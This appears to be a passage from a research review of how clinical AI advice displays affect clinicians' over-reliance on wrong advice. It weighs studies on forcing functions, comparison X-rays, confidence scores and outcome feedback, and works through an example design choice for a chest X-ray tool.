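The share of "deferential" participants, who got cases right only when the AI was right, did change. Among lay people, it was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the AI came first, though this difference was not significant. Among physicians who saw written explanations, it was 19 points higher. But the 153 physicians were split into eight groups of about 19, so 19 points is only three or four people.

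Besides the difference in timing, participants who decided first could still see the AI's advice when they gave their final answer, while those who saw the advice first could not. This could have reduced the AI's influence on the AI-first group's final answers and hidden part of the harm from seeing the advice first.

AI seems to improve average diagnostic performance whether it gives its opinion before or after the clinician. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. Asking clinicians to make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's therefore probably doesn't lower average accuracy much. It may also prevent some over-reliance, but there is still little evidence of this from clinicians.

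### Forcing people to engage

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think it through. Medicine already uses some, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether similar steps would make people examine an AI's explanations instead of just accepting its advice.

The study's 199 participants were online workers, not clinicians. They looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave them advice, which was right 75% of the time, and an explanation. In two ordinary displays, the advice and explanation appeared immediately. In three forcing designs, participants had to click to see the advice and explanation, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

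The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace:

| | Ordinary displays | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | 64% | 48% | – |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Correct over all cases | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than they would have without it. Accuracy over all cases barely changed. Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, the averages imply that accuracy when the advice was right fell from roughly 72% to 67%. People apparently caught more mistakes partly because they became less willing to follow the AI in general.

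The effect was also weaker for the complete task, in which participants had to choose the best replacement as well. In that task, they followed wrong advice 30% of the time with the ordinary displays and 26% with forcing, but the difference was not significant.

Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The group averages only partly support this. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but their trust in the AI and their wish to use the system frequently were not significantly lower. The stronger evidence is that participants who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong.

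Forcing may also help some people more than others. Among participants who enjoy effortful thinking, the share of complete answers that were correct despite wrong advice rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that was not statistically significant.

In a clinic, the main drawback of making clinicians wait for the AI's advice would be the added time. A 30-second wait on each of 60 scans adds half an hour to a reading session, and a busy radiologist might spend the wait on something else. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly in their effects, so there is no good reason yet to choose the wait over having clinicians click to see the advice or give their own answer first.

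### Showing evidence to compare

A developer can give clinicians something to check the AI's advice against, rather than slowing them down. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) tested a display that puts the AI's diagnosis beside four other X-rays that doctors had already confirmed show the same diagnosis. If the AI suggests a collapsed lung, for example, the clinician sees four X-rays of collapsed lungs and judges whether her patient's X-ray looks like them.

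The participants were 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, three with each of four displays, and chose from 14 options. The AI was correct about two-thirds of the time.

| Display | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis with saliency map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis with four confirmed X-rays | 69% | 27% |

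The comparison images may have helped physicians accept correct advice, but they didn't help when the advice was wrong. Even the gain with correct advice is uncertain, because each figure has a standard error of six or seven points. Solomon and colleagues give 70% as the display's overall accuracy, but that matches only its result for correct advice. Averaged over correct and wrong advice, accuracy would be about 55%, compared with about 52% for the diagnosis alone.

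The results with wrong advice don't show that the physicians resisted it. As in the skin experiment, physicians rarely got these cases right without AI, so their scores might not have dropped much even if they over-relied on it. Each physician also saw only about one wrong diagnosis per display.

Another weakness is that all four images illustrate the diagnosis the AI chose, so they don't show the doctor other possible diagnoses.

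Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025), in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, propose a display that presents the case for each of two competing diagnoses and leaves the clinician to judge between them. In one version, a single system justifies both diagnoses, while in the other, two separate systems justify one each. The team planned to compare both versions with ordinary advice on ten written cases, using medical students and clinicians, and to measure accuracy, confidence and how much participants felt the decision was their own.

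The paper contains no results because the team was still collecting data when it appeared. The design will make the results hard to interpret, because all participants read five cases with ordinary advice before the five with competing diagnoses, so any difference between the two sets could come from practice or fatigue.

In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses followed the top one most of the time, even when it was wrong. Showing two diagnoses without a ranking, with an argument for each, might avoid that problem. But if both are wrong, two good arguments could make a doctor less likely to think of a third.

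### Showing how reliable the AI is on similar cases

Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Confidence Scores* that clinicians need to know how reliable an AI is for the case in front of them. They base their recommendations on a study of 272 people. Participants made better decisions when told how well the AI had performed on similar past cases, but not when told its overall accuracy.

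The participants were not clinicians. The study appears to be the one that Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) had already reported in detail in *Beyond Predictions*. In that study, American adults recruited online used details such as age, education and type of work to guess whether a person earned more than $80,000. An AI that was right 80% of the time advised four of the five groups.

The researchers trained a second, simpler model on the AI's mistakes to produce the information about similar cases. This model sorted people into groups, and the display showed the share of each person's group that the AI had judged correctly, such as 82.5%.

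| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Advice alone | 79.0% |
| Advice and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Advice and a confidence score | 82.5% |
| Advice and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, and the ordinary confidence score was at least as effective as the information about similar people. Telling participants the AI's overall accuracy made them follow it more often without clearly improving their decisions.

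The results for wrong advice are more worrying. The AI was wrong in eight of the 40 cases. In half of these, the confidence score and the accuracy on similar people were both low, as they should be, and in the other half both were misleadingly high. Compared with advice alone, low figures reduced the odds of following the wrong advice by about 40% for the confidence score and 45% for the accuracy on similar people. High figures made the odds 2.8 times as high for the confidence score and 1.9 times as high for the accuracy on similar people.

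Gurney and colleagues describe the information about similar cases as "especially valuable" when the AI was wrong but confident. The earlier paper doesn't support this, because people who saw the information accepted more of the AI's confident mistakes than people who saw the advice alone. The information seemed to do less harm than the confidence score, but Behzad and colleagues found no significant difference between them.

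Reliability information, such as a confidence score, helps only to the extent that it is accurate. A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers with a score of 80% are right. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) notes that many deep-learning models give miscalibrated scores, which are technically difficult to correct. In the breast-scan research by Rezaeian and colleagues, high confidence scores led clinicians to over-rely on the AI.

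To show the AI's accuracy on similar patients, a hospital would need enough past cases with confirmed diagnoses. If the AI was right in 16 of 20 similar cases, the display would show 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 58% to 92%. Doctors might most want this information for rare conditions, which would have the fewest cases.

Participants in the income study also found out after every decision whether they had been right. They may have needed that feedback to learn how much weight to give the scores, and clinicians rarely get feedback that quickly.

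### Showing clinicians how their patients fared

Even immediate feedback doesn't necessarily correct a false belief that comes from an AI. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments with 223 people who said they were practising doctors. Each treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, without giving reasons. The labels were meaningless because the drug's effect was the same in both groups. After each decision, the doctor learned whether the patient had recovered.

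In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | Label | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
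| Effective drug | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors were more likely to treat the patients whom the AI favoured, and they kept believing that the drug worked better for those patients. In the second experiment, they also failed to notice that the drug did nothing.

The doctors' own treatment decisions made it hard to discover that the drug had no effect, because that requires comparing treated patients with untreated ones. In the second experiment, the average doctor treated about 23 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive, and about 16 of those 23 recovered. About five of the seven untreated patients also recovered, but so few cases were easy to overlook. A running table of recovery rates with and without the drug would have made the comparison obvious, but Vinas and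 colleagues didn't test one.

The doctors may have been less careless than these results suggest. They knew nothing about the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a classification system can be reasonable in such conditions, though they argue that the recoveries should still have changed the doctors' ratings. The experiments show that feedback wasn't enough, but they had no version without feedback, so it may still have helped.

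Feedback in real practice is usually worse. Confirmation of a diagnosis may take weeks and go to another department, and a doctor who wrongly dismisses a finding may never hear about it. A hospital that relies on experience to teach its staff when the AI is wrong should at least collect outcomes and show staff the rates, broken down by what the AI advised and what the doctor did.

### A worked choice: what to add to a written explanation

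Suppose a team has an AI that reads chest X-rays and explains each finding in writing. The team has the budget to add a heat map, a confidence score or a second written explanation.

The evidence favours the map, though it comes from a single experiment, on chest X-rays. Of the three, researchers have tested only the map as an addition to a written explanation with medically trained readers and wrong advice. It reduced over-reliance by about seven percentage points, but it also made participants less willing to accept correct advice when the explanation was poor.

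That drawback could matter more than the benefit if the AI is accurate. In 1,000 cases with an AI that is right 90% of the time, the map would stop doctors from accepting about seven of the AI's 100 wrong recommendations. But if it also made doctors just one percentage point less likely to accept correct recommendations, they would reject nine more of the 900 correct ones.

Whether to add a confidence score depends on what share of the AI's mistakes are made with high confidence, which the team can check in its own test data. If doctors would otherwise follow half of the wrong advice, and if they reacted to scores as participants in the income study did, a score would raise that rate to about 74% for high-confidence mistakes and lower it to about 38% for low-confidence ones. The score would then reduce over-reliance only if fewer than about a third of the AI's mistakes were high-confidence.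 This threshold is a guess for doctors because it comes from lay people estimating incomes, but a team that finds most of its AI's mistakes are high-confidence should probably not add the score.

A second text is the riskiest choice. If the same language model writes it, it will probably repeat the first explanation's claims, which clinicians could mistake for corroboration. The nearest evidence is *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of 46 physicians. When the AI's advice had a supporting citation, physicians switched to correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without one, but they kept their own correct answer against wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92%. A citation isn't a second explanation, and part of the difference may come from the cases themselves, but a drop that large is a good reason to test more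 supporting text before adding it. A text arguing for a different diagnosis might work better, but that is also guesswork.

Before releasing the map, the team should run a trial that compares text alone with text plus the map, using the clinicians who will work with the system. The wrong advice in the trial should be mistakes the AI has actually made, including missed diseases as well as false alarms, because the chest X-ray experiment tested only false alarms. If the software will ask clinicians for a first diagnosis, the trial should too. A separate group should read the same images without AI so the team can tell which mistakes the AI caused.

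The main outcome should be the share of wrong advice that clinicians follow. If the map cut this from 40% to 33%, the team would need about 740 responses to wrong advice with each display for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fifty clinicians who each read 15 cases with wrong advice per display would provide 750. This calculation assumes that responses are independent, so the team would have to adjust it for repeated readers and images. The team should also include as many different mistakes as it can find, and decide in advance how much less often clinicians could accept right advice before the loss became intolerable.

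A reading trial leaves out the interruptions and competing tasks of a hospital. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* placed 38 intensive care physicians in a physical simulation for about an hour each. Before anyone uses the map on patients, the team could test it in a similar way and include some of the AI's real mistakes among the cases.
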